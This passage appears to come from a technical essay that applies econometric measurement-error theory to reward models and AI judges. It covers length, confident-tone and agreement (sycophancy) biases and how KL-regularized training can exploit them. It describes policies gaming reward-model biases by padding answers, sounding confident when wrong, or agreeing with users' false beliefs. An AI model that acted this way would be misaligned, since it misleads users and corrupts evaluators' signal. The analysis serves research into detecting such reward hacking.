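Comparing two answers to one prompt also subtracts one score from another, which removes both the error the answers share, such as a prompt-level offset, and the quality they share. The shared quality is usually large, since most answers to an easy question are good and most answers to a very hard one are poor. Suppose V has variance 1 over all answers and a correlation of 0.8 between two answers to the same prompt, while the error has variance 0.25 and a correlation of 0.2. The reliability ratio is then 0.8 for single scores but 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5 for the gap between two answers to one prompt. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9 instead, the ratio for the gap would be 0.89, higher than for single scores.

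In Landesberg's test, the GPT-5 judge's scores tracked the labels less closely among answers to the same prompt than across all answers, which is more like the unfavorable case.

### Prediction error

A person who doesn't know the exact answer to a survey question may give a best guess. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, worked out what follows if the guess is optimal given what the person knows, that is, if

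R = E[V | information].

An optimal guess leaves no pattern in its errors that the guesser could have used, so X is unrelated to R. It must then be related to V. From V = R − X we get

Cov(V, X) = −Var(X) and Var(R) = Var(V) − Var(X).

Statisticians call error with this structure Berkson error. Its effects are the reverse of those of classical error. Since Cov(V, R) equals Var(R), the reliability ratio is 1, and using R as an explanatory variable causes no bias. Using R as the outcome pulls the slope toward zero. If V has variance 1 and X has variance 0.25, the slope falls to 0.75 of its true value, provided the error is related to W only through V. Hyslop and Imbens warn in the 2000 working-paper version that instrumental variables, a standard remedy for classical error, can introduce bias here.

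Suppose a reward model cannot check facts, and half of the confident answers it sees deserve an 8 and the other half a 4. If it has learned the average, it gives all of them a 6. The error is −2 on the good answers and +2 on the bad ones, so it is strongly related to quality. Yet the mean quality of answers that score 6 is 6. More generally, with pure prediction error the calibration curve E[V given R = r] equals r. A judge that avoids the ends of the scale also underrates good answers and overrates bad ones, but its scores needn't be right on average. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the error relates to the score as well as to true quality.

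*Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression* (Nalewaik, 2008) shows that when the outcome in a regression has prediction error, the slope on a regressor W is unbiased if the prediction was based on information that included W, and biased if W carries information that the prediction lacks. If a reward model can detect length but can't check facts, a regression of its scores would estimate the relation between length and quality without bias, but would underestimate the relation between factual accuracy and quality.

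Nalewaik's evidence comes from official statistics on American output growth, where early estimates vary less than revised ones. This can't happen if revision merely removes classical noise. The early figures are closer to best guesses made from incomplete data. Even revised growth in gross domestic product after 1984 captured at most about 70% of the variance of true growth, by a calculation that assumes negligible noise. When Nalewaik regressed growth on stock and bond prices, the slopes became larger as better growth figures replaced poorer ones. Prediction error in the outcome also removes some of the scatter around the regression line, which makes results look more precise than they would with true values. An evaluation that relies on a judge with this kind of error can have the same false precision.

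The favorable result for explanatory variables requires a best guess that uses the available information properly. With several explanatory variables, the result can still fail if their guesses draw on different information. Economists who estimate the effects of schools and teachers often pull noisy estimates toward the average, a step known as shrinkage. *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct* (2025) disputes the belief, held by many economists, that this step corrects attenuation in later regressions. Scaling down a noisy judge's scores therefore does not by itself turn the judge's error into prediction error.

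### Yes-or-no variables

When V can only be 0 or 1, an error can't be classical. A checker can only score a right answer (V = 1) correctly or too low, and a wrong answer (V = 0) correctly or too high. Errors are therefore always negatively related to V, as *The neglected problem of measurement error in categorical data* (1985) pointed out, and they usually have a nonzero mean.

Let m be the share of right answers that the checker fails and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. The average error at each true value is

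E[X | V] = f − (f + m) · V,

so δ = −(f + m). With R as the outcome, slopes shrink by the factor 1 − f − m if m and f do not vary with W. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* gives the corresponding result for models of yes-or-no choices, in which the distortion is proportional to the sum of the two error rates.

With R as the explanatory variable, the reliability ratio is

P(right | passed) − P(right | failed).

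The ratio depends on how common right answers are. Here it equals the share of right answers among those that pass the checker minus the share among those that fail. Suppose the checker makes a mistake on 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are right, the ratio is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If only one answer in ten is right, half of those that pass are wrong, and the ratio drops to 0.49. The same checker is therefore a much less reliable guide on hard problems, where right answers are rarer. Automatic tests for computer code are a common source of this error in training, because they pass some faulty programs and fail some correct ones.

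A scale with more than two steps has the same problem at its ends. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge can't overrate an answer that deserves a 10. Bingley and Martinello found non-classical error in years of schooling, which is also bounded, but could not reject classical error in income.

### Differential error

The types so far describe how an error relates to V and R. An error can also depend on something else. It is nondifferential with respect to a variable W if, once we fix V, the score has the same distribution at every value of W:

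P(R ≤ r | V, W) = P(R ≤ r | V) for every r.

If this condition fails, the error is differential. For example, a judge that gives a longer answer more points than an equally good shorter one makes an error that is differential with respect to length. Nondifferential error can still depend on V, so a mean-reverting error may be differential or nondifferential.

*Measurement Error in Nonlinear Models* (2006), the standard textbook by Carroll and colleagues, uses the term "surrogate" for a measure that satisfies the condition, and deals mostly with that case. *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error* (Imai and Yamamoto, 2010) studies what happens when the condition fails. In that paper, W is the outcome of a study, and the condition is stated with other observed traits also held fixed.

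Their example is a national forum held in São Tomé and Príncipe in 2004. Citizens discussed spending priorities in 148 groups, each with a randomly assigned leader. Researchers wanted to know whether leaders influenced their groups' decisions, but they asked for the leaders' views about a week after the meetings. By then a leader might have adopted the group's view, or claimed to share it in order to look effective. On one question, 71% of groups chose roads between major centers when the leader reported favoring them, compared with 51% when the leader reported favoring village roads. If the leaders' reports are taken at face value, leaders moved the decision by 19 percentage points.

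Imai and Yamamoto then asked which effects were compatible with the data if the reports might depend on the outcome. Under weak assumptions, the effect could be anywhere from −0.86 to 1. They narrowed the range by assuming that leaders whose group agreed with them reported their views truthfully, and that 19% of leaders had favored the major roads beforehand. The 19% comes from a survey of citizens taken before the forum, and they call its use tenuous because leaders may differ from citizens. With both assumptions, the effect was between −0.75 and −0.46, the opposite sign from the naive estimate. If these assumptions hold, differential error reversed the sign of the estimate, whereas classical error in an explanatory variable would only have made the effect look too small.

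The single-firm earnings study contains a milder case. In the 1986 data, an extra year of education went with 1.8% higher earnings in the company's records and 2.5% in the interviews. Mean reversion can't explain this, because it would have made the interview figure smaller, so the error must have depended on education in some other way. In the 1982 data, the interviews understated the payoff to years with the company, at 1.1% per year compared with 1.4% in the records. Bound and colleagues traced much of this to layoffs. Workers who had been out of work, mostly those with shorter service, tended to overstate their earnings, perhaps by reporting a typical year.

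### When a judge compares two models

Developers often use a judge to decide which of two models is better. This amounts to a regression of R on a variable W that is 0 for model A's answers and 1 for model B's. The slope is the difference between the two average scores, so the outcome formula becomes

judged gap = true gap + (average error on B − average error on A).

An average error that is the same for both models cancels when their scores are compared. If the error is nondifferential and its average is linear in V with slope δ, the judged gap is 1 + δ times the true gap. A judge with δ = −0.2 would understate the better model's lead by 20% but would still pick the better model. A differential error can make the judge pick the wrong one.

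Suppose model A always writes 200 words and model B always writes 500. The judge assesses quality perfectly, then adds 0.2 points per 100 words.

| | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true quality V | 7.0 | 6.6 | −0.4 |
| Average error X | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Average score R | 7.4 | 7.6 | +0.2 |

The long-winded model, B, scores higher although it is worse, and testing on more prompts makes this wrong result look more certain. If the score gap on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 2 points, B's average lead is one standard error after 100 prompts, which could easily be luck, and ten standard errors after 10,000 prompts.

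The usual check on a judge, correlating its scores with true quality, would not catch the problem. The correlation is perfect within each model's answers. If quality has a standard deviation of 2 points within each model, the correlation over both models' answers together is 0.99. Comparing the models' answers to the same prompt doesn't help either, because only one of the two answers gets the extra points.

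One judge can make several of these errors at once, and differential error can combine with any of the others. The table assumes that the first four types are nondifferential.

| Type of error | Defining relation | Slope when R is explanatory | Slope when R is the outcome | Reward-model case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | X unrelated to V and to everything else | Too small | Unbiased | An AI judge's score for the same answer varies at random between runs |
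| Mean-reverting | X = c + δV + noise, −1 < δ < 0 | Usually too small, but can be too large | Too small, by the factor 1 + δ | A judge avoids the top and bottom of the scale |
| Prediction (Berkson type) | X unrelated to R | Unbiased | Too small if W carries information that R lacks | A reward model that can't check facts gives confident answers their average quality |
| Yes-or-no | δ = −(f + m) | Usually too small, especially when right answers are rare | Too small, by the factor 1 − f − m | Automatic tests pass some faulty programs and fail some correct ones |
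| Differential | R depends on W after V is fixed | Can have the wrong size or sign | Can have the wrong size or sign | A judge gives extra points for length or for one model's style |

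## How judges' preferences for length, confidence and agreement enter the reward

The judge in the last example rated quality perfectly and then added 0.2 points per 100 words. Reward models can learn the same error from their training data, because the people and AI systems that supply the comparisons are also swayed by an answer's length, tone and agreement with the user.

### What a reward model learns from biased choices

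Suppose judges choose by V + γL instead of by true quality V, where L is a feature of the answer, such as its length in hundreds of words, and γ is the extra weight judges give each unit of it. V already includes the feature's real value, so if judges prefer a fuller explanation because it is more useful, that preference is part of V, not γ. The reward in the Bradley–Terry model is then V + γL. With γ = 0.2, an answer 300 words longer than an equally good one wins σ(0.6), or about 65%, of comparisons.

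Now suppose we fit a reward model to unlimited comparisons. Shapira and colleagues split its average training loss into two parts. One is the randomness of the choices themselves, which no reward model can reduce. The other is the KL divergence between the real choice probabilities and the predicted ones, which is zero only when they match. Since σ is strictly increasing, matching probabilities mean matching score differences. A flexible enough reward model therefore learns

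R = V + γL + a constant for each prompt.

The constant is harmless, as we saw, so the error that matters is γL.

More data makes the estimate of γ more precise without moving it toward zero. After a thousand comparisons the estimate might be 0.15 or 0.25, and after a million it will be very close to 0.2. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which choices reveal the difference between two answers' rewards. One condition is that the people who judge one kind of text don't differ systematically from those who judge another. But even under these conditions, choices reveal only the scores that judges act on. A group of judges that overvalues length can make the same choices as a group to whom length really is worth that much. Telling the two groups apart requires evidence about V from outside the comparisons.

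The premium also determines how the error relates to quality:

Cov(V, X) = γ · Cov(V, L).

Suppose each extra point of quality comes with 50 extra words. With a length premium of γ = 0.2 per 100 words, the slope of the error on quality, δ, is 0.1, and the reward exaggerates good answers' lead by 10%. If each extra point of quality came with 50 fewer words, δ would be −0.1 and the error would be mean-reverting. The same premium can therefore make δ positive or negative, depending on how length varies with quality in the reference policy's answers. A length penalty, where γ is negative, reverses both signs.

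### Features that stand in for something else

A reward model can reward a feature even if the judges do not. Suppose the judges check every fact and care only about accuracy, which is worth 2 points, but the reward model can detect only tone. Suppose also that confident answers are right 75% of the time and hesitant ones 50% of the time. Confident answers then win 59.5% of comparisons against hesitant ones, so the best-fitting reward gives confidence a bonus of log(0.595/0.405), or 0.39 points.

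Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the coefficients on correlated variables include its effect. Unlimited data would not remove this bias either, but a reward model that could check facts would not have it.

The bonus judges give for confidence is close to prediction error, since confident answers are half a point better on average. The bonus stays roughly accurate only while they keep that advantage. If a policy learns to sound confident about everything, it still earns the bonus, but its tone no longer indicates accuracy.

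Judges who cannot check facts may rely on length, confidence and agreement instead. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, notes that reward models often give too much weight to length and agreement and too little to factual correctness. It attributes much of this to annotators' knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases.

### Why correlated features are hard to separate

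Even when the judges' choices are sound, a limited dataset may not show which feature they were responding to. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider two features that both affect the reward. For each pair of answers, take the difference in the first feature and the difference in the second. If these differences are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ, they have opposite signs with probability

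1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

At ρ = 0.9, the two features favor different answers in about 14% of comparisons. In the other 86%, one answer is ahead on both features, so any reward with positive weights on both scores that answer higher. If choices are noisy, how often that answer wins also gives some information about the weights. Even so, to estimate each weight equally well, we need roughly 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many comparisons as with uncorrelated features, which is about five times as many at ρ = 0.9.

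Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label pairs of answers. They then trained reward models on 15,000 pairs at each of four correlations, giving the models only the texts and the labels. The table also shows the share of conflicting pairs that the formula predicts.

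| Correlation in training | Predicted share of pairs where the features conflict | Accuracy on new pairs like the training pairs | Accuracy on pairs where the features conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy is lower on conflicting pairs even at zero correlation, probably because the two differences partly cancel, leaving a smaller gap in reward. But this shortfall grows from about 5 points to 10 as the correlation rises to 0.9. Accuracy on pairs like the training pairs hardly changes, so an ordinary held-out test would miss most of the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

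Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical problem that unlimited data would solve, which is true in their experiment because the labels came from the true reward. If the labels also reflect judges' preferences for length, confidence or agreement, unlimited data would only make the estimate of those preferences exact, without removing them from the reward.

Pairs in which people prefer the shorter or less heavily formatted response are valuable because they are rare. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects them from a large set of human choices to build a test set. This test set can show that a reward model favors length more than people do, but it can't reveal a bias that people share, because their choices define the right answers.

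### Length

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely length can track intended quality. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 30 legal tasks under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. Practicing lawyers then made 1,530 pairwise choices and preferred the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time. That answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so only about 11 could separate a preference for quality from a preference for length.

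Yang and colleagues then kept each excellent answer and regenerated the weaker one to be longer by about as many words as it had previously been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these new pairs. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 41).

We can convert this result into Bradley–Terry points if we assume that the rewrite only reversed the contribution of length. The log-odds of choosing the excellent answer were 0.86 before the rewrite and −0.25 after it. Half their sum, 0.30, is the advantage from quality, and half their difference, 0.56, is the advantage from being longer. A reward model trained on these choices would reward extra length almost twice as much as the intended difference in quality. Yang and colleagues make a similar calculation in percentage points and associate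 about 66% of the original preference for excellent answers with length.

Part of that 0.56 may reflect quality rather than a premium on length. The longer rewrites may contain more useful analysis, and good legal work often takes more words because it covers exceptions and details. The estimate is also imprecise, since the interval for the share not associated with length runs from 6% to 57%. In the original comparisons, the size of the length difference seemed to matter little. Lawyers chose the better answer in 64% of the pairs with the smallest word gaps and 66% of those with the largest. They may respond more to which answer is longer than to how much longer it is, in which case a fixed premium per word would describe their choices poorly.

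For AI judges, *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from completeness by comparing some answers with expanded versions that are longer but no better, and other, complete answers with truncated versions. On a scale where zero means no preference, the bias toward the expanded version was +0.40 for the judge listed as Pro, +0.44 for Llama and +0.24 for Flash, but −0.12 for Claude. All four usually preferred the complete answer to the truncated one, with accuracies of 100% for Pro, 88% for Llama, 100% for Flash and 96% for Claude. This is what we would expect if the first three judges choose by V + γL with a positive γ. Their preference for length shows up only in the first comparison, because in the second the complete answer is both longer and better.

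Reward models differ even in whether they reward or penalize length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is the shorter or the wordier version.

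An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, was no better than chance at choosing the correct answer when the two answers had similar lengths, but it usually chose correctly when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

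A simple correlation between reward and length would be misleading for these newer models. On RewardBench2, a general test set for reward models, the correlation was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and still 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalizes wordiness when correctness is fixed. Longer answers in that test set may tend to be better, or may tend to be responses to prompts on which all answers score well. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation across the five models was only 0.10 on general instructions and 0.08 on mathematics problems.

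Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a reward's measured reliance on a feature depends on the set of answers as well as on the reward model. The relation between length and quality also depends on the set of answers. Length tracked quality almost perfectly in the legal answers, but in the expanded answers and the wordy mathematics solutions it was made uninformative about quality by design. If a reference policy's longer answers tend to be better, a reward model that favors length has an error that covaries positively with quality, while the newer models' penalty on length makes the covariance negative. If the policy pads its weaker answers, the signs are reversed.

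### Confident tone

Tone is harder to classify than length because confidence improves a right answer but makes a wrong one more harmful. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers.

They tested this ranking by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers from four question sets. All five reward models favored direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones, reversing the order at the bottom of the ranking. Hedging the correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

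A second test appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer and recorded which label received the highest reward. A well-behaved reward model would favor high confidence on questions where it can identify the correct answer, and lower confidence elsewhere. The favored label correlated at most weakly with the model's own correctness, with coefficients of 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for a model from the Allen Institute for AI, 0.18 and 0.07 for two other Skywork models, and zero for the DeBERTa model.

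These tests measure the premium in the reward model but do not show what caused it. Human or AI judges may have preferred a confident tone, or hedged answers may have been wrong more often in the training data. Asking judges to choose between answers that differ only in tone would help separate the two explanations. *BiasReducer* describes a judge benchmark with categories for assertiveness, length and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

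The sign of the covariance depends on how well the reference policy's tone matches its accuracy. Suppose four kinds of answer have the true utilities in the table, which follow the ranking above. The reward model gives 2 points for being right and 1 point for being direct.

| Answer | V | R | X | Share, well-calibrated policy | Share, overconfident policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, direct | 3 | 3 | 0 | 40% | 45% |
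| Right, hedged | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong, hedged | 1 | 0 | −1 | 40% | 5% |
| Wrong, direct | 0 | 1 | +1 | 10% | 45% |
| Cov(V, X) | | | | +0.14 | −0.65 |

Both policies are right half the time. The well-calibrated policy hedges most of its wrong answers, and the reward model underrates those answers, so the reward model's signed error tends to be low where quality is low. The overconfident policy states most of its wrong answers directly, and the reward model overrates them. The same reward model's error is therefore positively correlated with quality under the well-calibrated policy and strongly negatively correlated under the overconfident one.

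Training does not always increase a feature that earns higher reward in paired tests. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models above, with β = 0.02. The policy's expressed confidence stayed at its starting level. Confidence rose only when they added a length penalty, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions then fell. They describe length and confidence as correlated features, so penalizing one can change the other.

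### Agreement with the user

Shapira and colleagues study prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Some answers agree with the belief and others correct it. They call a comparison between one of each a mixed pair. If P is the probability that judges prefer the agreeing answer in a mixed pair, their mixed-pair bias statistic is

B = average of log(P/(1 − P)) over mixed pairs,

with both answers sampled from the reference policy.

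Their Theorem 4 assumes that the judges' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and that the comparison data are unlimited. B then equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers, because the log-odds in each mixed pair equal the difference between the two rewards, and the average of those differences is the difference between the two averages. Agreeing answers therefore have a higher average reward exactly when B is positive, and in that case weak optimization makes agreement more common.

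We can also write this in terms of the premium:

B = (average V of agreeing answers − average V of correcting answers) + γ.

If corrections are worth 1 point more than agreement and judges add 0.6 for agreement, B is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The reward still favors correction, but by 0.4 points instead of 1. B is negative whenever the premium for agreement is smaller than the quality lost by agreeing, so judges can be biased even when B is negative.

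Shapira and colleagues prove that B and the share of comparisons that agreeing answers win can point in opposite directions, so the share is not a safe substitute for B. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are plausible and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the plausible answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so B is −0.09. Despite the negative B, if all corrections have the same reward, training makes agreement more common once t exceeds about 0.1, because the policy can drop the absurd answers and keep the plausible ones.

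Real choices rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and Theorem 5 allows for this. Let ε be the average difference between the real and fitted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between a and 1 − a. Then

gap in average reward ≥ B − ε/(a(1 − a)).

With a = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, the correction is 0.33, so any B above 0.33 guarantees that the reward favors agreement. If agreeing answers had the same chance of winning in every mixed pair, a B above 0.33 would mean that they win more than 58% of the time.

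Some such correction is necessary. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers, in which a and b agree with the user and c and d correct the user. Judges usually prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b, a cycle that no single score can reproduce. In this example, B is 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward is on average 0.07 higher for the corrections than for the answers that agree.

### How often reward models favor agreement

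Shapira and colleagues measured how often the gap is positive on question-answering prompts in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with the model instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to be accurate and correct any mistake. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers meant to support the user had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

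This figure could understate or overstate the bias. It leaves out prompts where the premium is too small to outweigh the loss of quality. But the two instructions may also have changed the answers' style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the agreeing answers may sound more encouraging or assertive, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Agreement is also not an error in one of their listed prompt templates, where the user suggests the correct answer, or in one of their example prompts, which asks for the model's favorite color.

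They then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and used the same reward model to pick the best of n ordinary answers from a different model. As n increased, agreement with the user became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on prompts with a negative gap. Some consistency was likely, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. It is more informative that a gap measured on answers written to instruction also predicted how agreement changed in another model's ordinary answers. That model also agreed with users more often after PPO training.

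Fein and colleagues used a stricter test on newer reward models. They kept only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest without any suggestion from the user. They then added a suggestion and measured how often the reward model favored it. The ideal rate is 0% for wrong suggestions and 100% for correct ones.

| Reward model | Favors the user's wrong answer | Favors the user's correct answer |
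|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The AllenAI result looks most like a preference for agreement, because the model nearly always favors a correct suggestion and also favors most wrong ones. The DeBERTa result is harder to interpret because a correct suggestion reversed a correct ranking 40% of the time, which a preference for agreement can't explain. Adding almost any suggestion may change that model's ranking, and this probably accounts for some of the 63% too.

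### Why judges reward agreement

Judges may favor agreement because it seems supportive or polite, even if they don't share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Judges may also share the user's false belief and choose the answer that confirms it.

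Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as often happens when companies collect choices from users. They expect independent judges to produce less biased rewards, though these judges can still share a misconception or prefer a supportive tone.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show a related problem in a dataset where some judges looked for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When each group judged only its own kind of prompt, their simplest reward model predicted 64.1% of choices on the usual combinations of judge and prompt, but only 54.9% when they swapped the prompts. When they assigned prompts to the two groups at random, the figures were 60.9% and 60.0%. The experiment shows that a reward model can fail to separate what judges want from the kind of prompt they write,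 though it does not measure agreement bias.

Whether agreement tracks quality on a given prompt depends on whether the user is right. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers to each prompt agree with the user, correct answers are worth 1 point more than wrong ones, and the reward model adds a bonus of 0.6 for agreement. The covariance between error and quality is then +0.15 when the user is right and −0.15 when the user is wrong. If users are right on 80% of prompts, the average covariance is +0.09, which makes the error look favorable. But on the other 20%, the bonus cancels 60% of the reward's preference for the correct answer, and a bonus above 1 would reverse that preference.

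## What correlated error does to the optimal policy

In the last example, a bonus for agreement made the reward's error negatively correlated with quality whenever the user was wrong. Correct answers still scored higher than incorrect ones, so training would have improved accuracy, but more slowly. The sign of the correlation therefore doesn't determine whether training improves accuracy.

We can work out the effect of a correlated error precisely for the tilted policy, which is the exact optimum of KL-regularized training. We fix a single prompt and write E_t, Var_t and Cov_t for averages, variances and covariances under the policy at optimization pressure t = 1/β, and we assume these are finite.

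### How fast quality changes

Average quality under the tilted policy is E₀[V · exp(tR)] / E₀[exp(tR)]. Differentiating with respect to t gives

rate of change of average V = E_t[VR] − E_t[V] · E_t[R] = Cov_t(V, R).

Since R = V + X, this equals

Var_t(V) + Cov_t(V, X).

The identity from Shapira and colleagues in the first section gives the total change in average V from the reference policy, whereas this one gives the rate of change at each t. It resembles the earlier approximation for weak optimization, but it is exact at every t because it uses the covariance under the current policy instead of the reference policy.

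If the error is independent of quality, tilting preserves the independence, so Cov_t(V, X) stays at zero. Otherwise the covariance can change during training. For the three answers in the first section, it changes a great deal:

| t | Var_t(V) | Cov_t(V, X) | Rate of change of average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | −0.08 | +0.19 |
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.37 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.72 | −1.01 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0.96 | −1.45 | −0.48 |

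Under the reference policy, the overrated answer is so rare that it barely affects the covariance. As training makes it more common, the covariance grows faster than the variance of V. The two cancel at t ≈ 1.15, where average V peaks at 1.50.

Real training only approximates this optimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) uses samples from a reference model to estimate the highest reward that any method could reach at each KL budget. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to this limit, while the common training methods PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it.

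### The extra weight on each level of quality

We can also group outputs by quality. The tilted policy produces quality v with probability proportional to

p(v) · exp(tv) · w_t(v), where w_t(v) = E₀[exp(tX) given V = v].

A perfect reward would give only the first two factors, so the third contains the whole effect of the error on quality. If the error is independent of true quality, w_t(v) is the same for every v and cancels. At the same β, training on R produces higher quality than training on V if w_t(v) rises with v, and lower quality if it falls. If w_t(v) falls faster than exp(tv) rises, quality drops below the reference policy's.

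Gans derives this factor for a reward of the form R = αq + (1 − α)s. Here q is the probability that an answer is acceptable, s is a spurious feature that the reward also favors, and α is between 0 and 1. The weight on acceptability q is then exp(tαq) · E₀[exp(t(1 − α)s) given q]. Gans illustrates it with three outputs and α = 0.6:

| Output | Reference probability | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward R |
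|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy, acceptability averages 0.743 and has a correlation of 0.88 with the reward. But output 3 has the highest reward, so as β goes to zero, the policy puts all its probability on that output and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

Output 3 scores only 0.02 points higher than output 1, so this decline takes very strong optimization. As β decreases, average acceptability first rises to 0.86, at β ≈ 0.035, and falls below its starting value only once β is below about 0.008. At β = 0.01, the acceptability factor favors output 1 over output 3 by e³⁰, while the spurious factor favors output 3 by e³². The net factor of e², or about 7.4, in favor of output 3 is still too small to make it more likely than output 1, which started out 24.5 times as likely.

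The error affects quality only through w_t(v). An independent error of any size therefore causes no loss of quality at any β, and in the normal case below, the loss from training on R instead of V at the same β grows only in proportion to t. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula for this loss and conclude, because it contains exp(tX), that the loss grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β, but these two cases show that this isn't true in general.

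### Errors that change in proportion to quality

Suppose the error has the linear form

X = δV + U,

where the noise U is independent of V. A constant could be added too, but it would cancel within the prompt. A judge who avoids the ends of the scale has a negative δ, and one who exaggerates differences in quality has a positive δ. The exponent in the tilted policy becomes

tR = t(1 + δ) · [V + U/(1 + δ)].

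If δ is above −1, the problem reduces to the independent case, with error U/(1 + δ) and KL penalty weight β/(1 + δ). Average V therefore never falls as t rises, and V has the same distribution that a perfect reward would produce at that penalty weight.

For example, a judge with δ = −0.2 at β = 0.1 produces the same quality as a perfect judge at β = 0.125. Developers could recover the lost quality by lowering β to 0.08, but if the noise is normal, this would raise the KL divergence due to the noise by about 56%.

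So a linear correlation between error and quality does not break the guarantee, however strong it is. For example, a noiseless judge might score every answer at a tenth of its true quality, so that R = 0.1V and X = −0.9V. The correlation is then −1, yet the judge ranks every pair of answers correctly. Training on these scores at β gives the same policy as training on V at 10β.

At δ = −1, the reward does not depend on quality, and training leaves the distribution of V unchanged. Below −1, better answers tend to score lower, and training lowers average V from the start. The judge in the first section who swapped the scores of two answers had a slope of −2, because the error fell by two points for each additional point of quality.

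The slope depends on the size of the error as well as on the correlation:

δ = Corr(V, X) · (standard deviation of X) / (standard deviation of V).

A slope below −1 is therefore impossible if the error varies less than quality does among answers to the same prompt. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup et al., 2026) proves a related result for bounded rewards without assuming a linear error. If the error's variance is smaller than the variance of V, sufficiently weak optimization raises average V. Stronger optimization is not guaranteed to do so when the error's average is nonlinear in V or its spread changes with V.

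### Comparing policies at the same β can mislead

The earlier agreement bonus of 0.6 also fits the linear form. When the user is right, δ is +0.6, so training acts like training on a perfect reward with β/1.6 in place of β. When the user is wrong, δ is −0.6 and the equivalent value is β/0.4, so the effective optimization pressure is four times as strong when the user is right.

Suppose half the reference answers are correct, β is 0.5, and users are right on 80% of prompts.

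| | Correct when user is right | Correct when user is wrong | Correct overall | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reward, β = 0.5 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0.33 |
| Reward with agreement bonus, β = 0.5 | 96% | 69% | 91% | 0.44 |
| Perfect reward, β lowered to match KL | 93% | 93% | 93% | 0.44 |

The perfect reward gives higher overall accuracy than the biased one when both are allowed the same average KL. At the same β, the biased reward gives higher overall accuracy because it moves the policy further from the reference. The overall figure also doesn't show the loss on prompts where the user is wrong.

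### Checkers that pass or fail

A checker that marks answers as right or wrong doesn't fit the linear form with independent noise, because its possible errors differ for right and wrong answers. The weight formula still covers it. Let m again be the share of right answers that the checker fails and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. Training multiplies the odds of a right answer by

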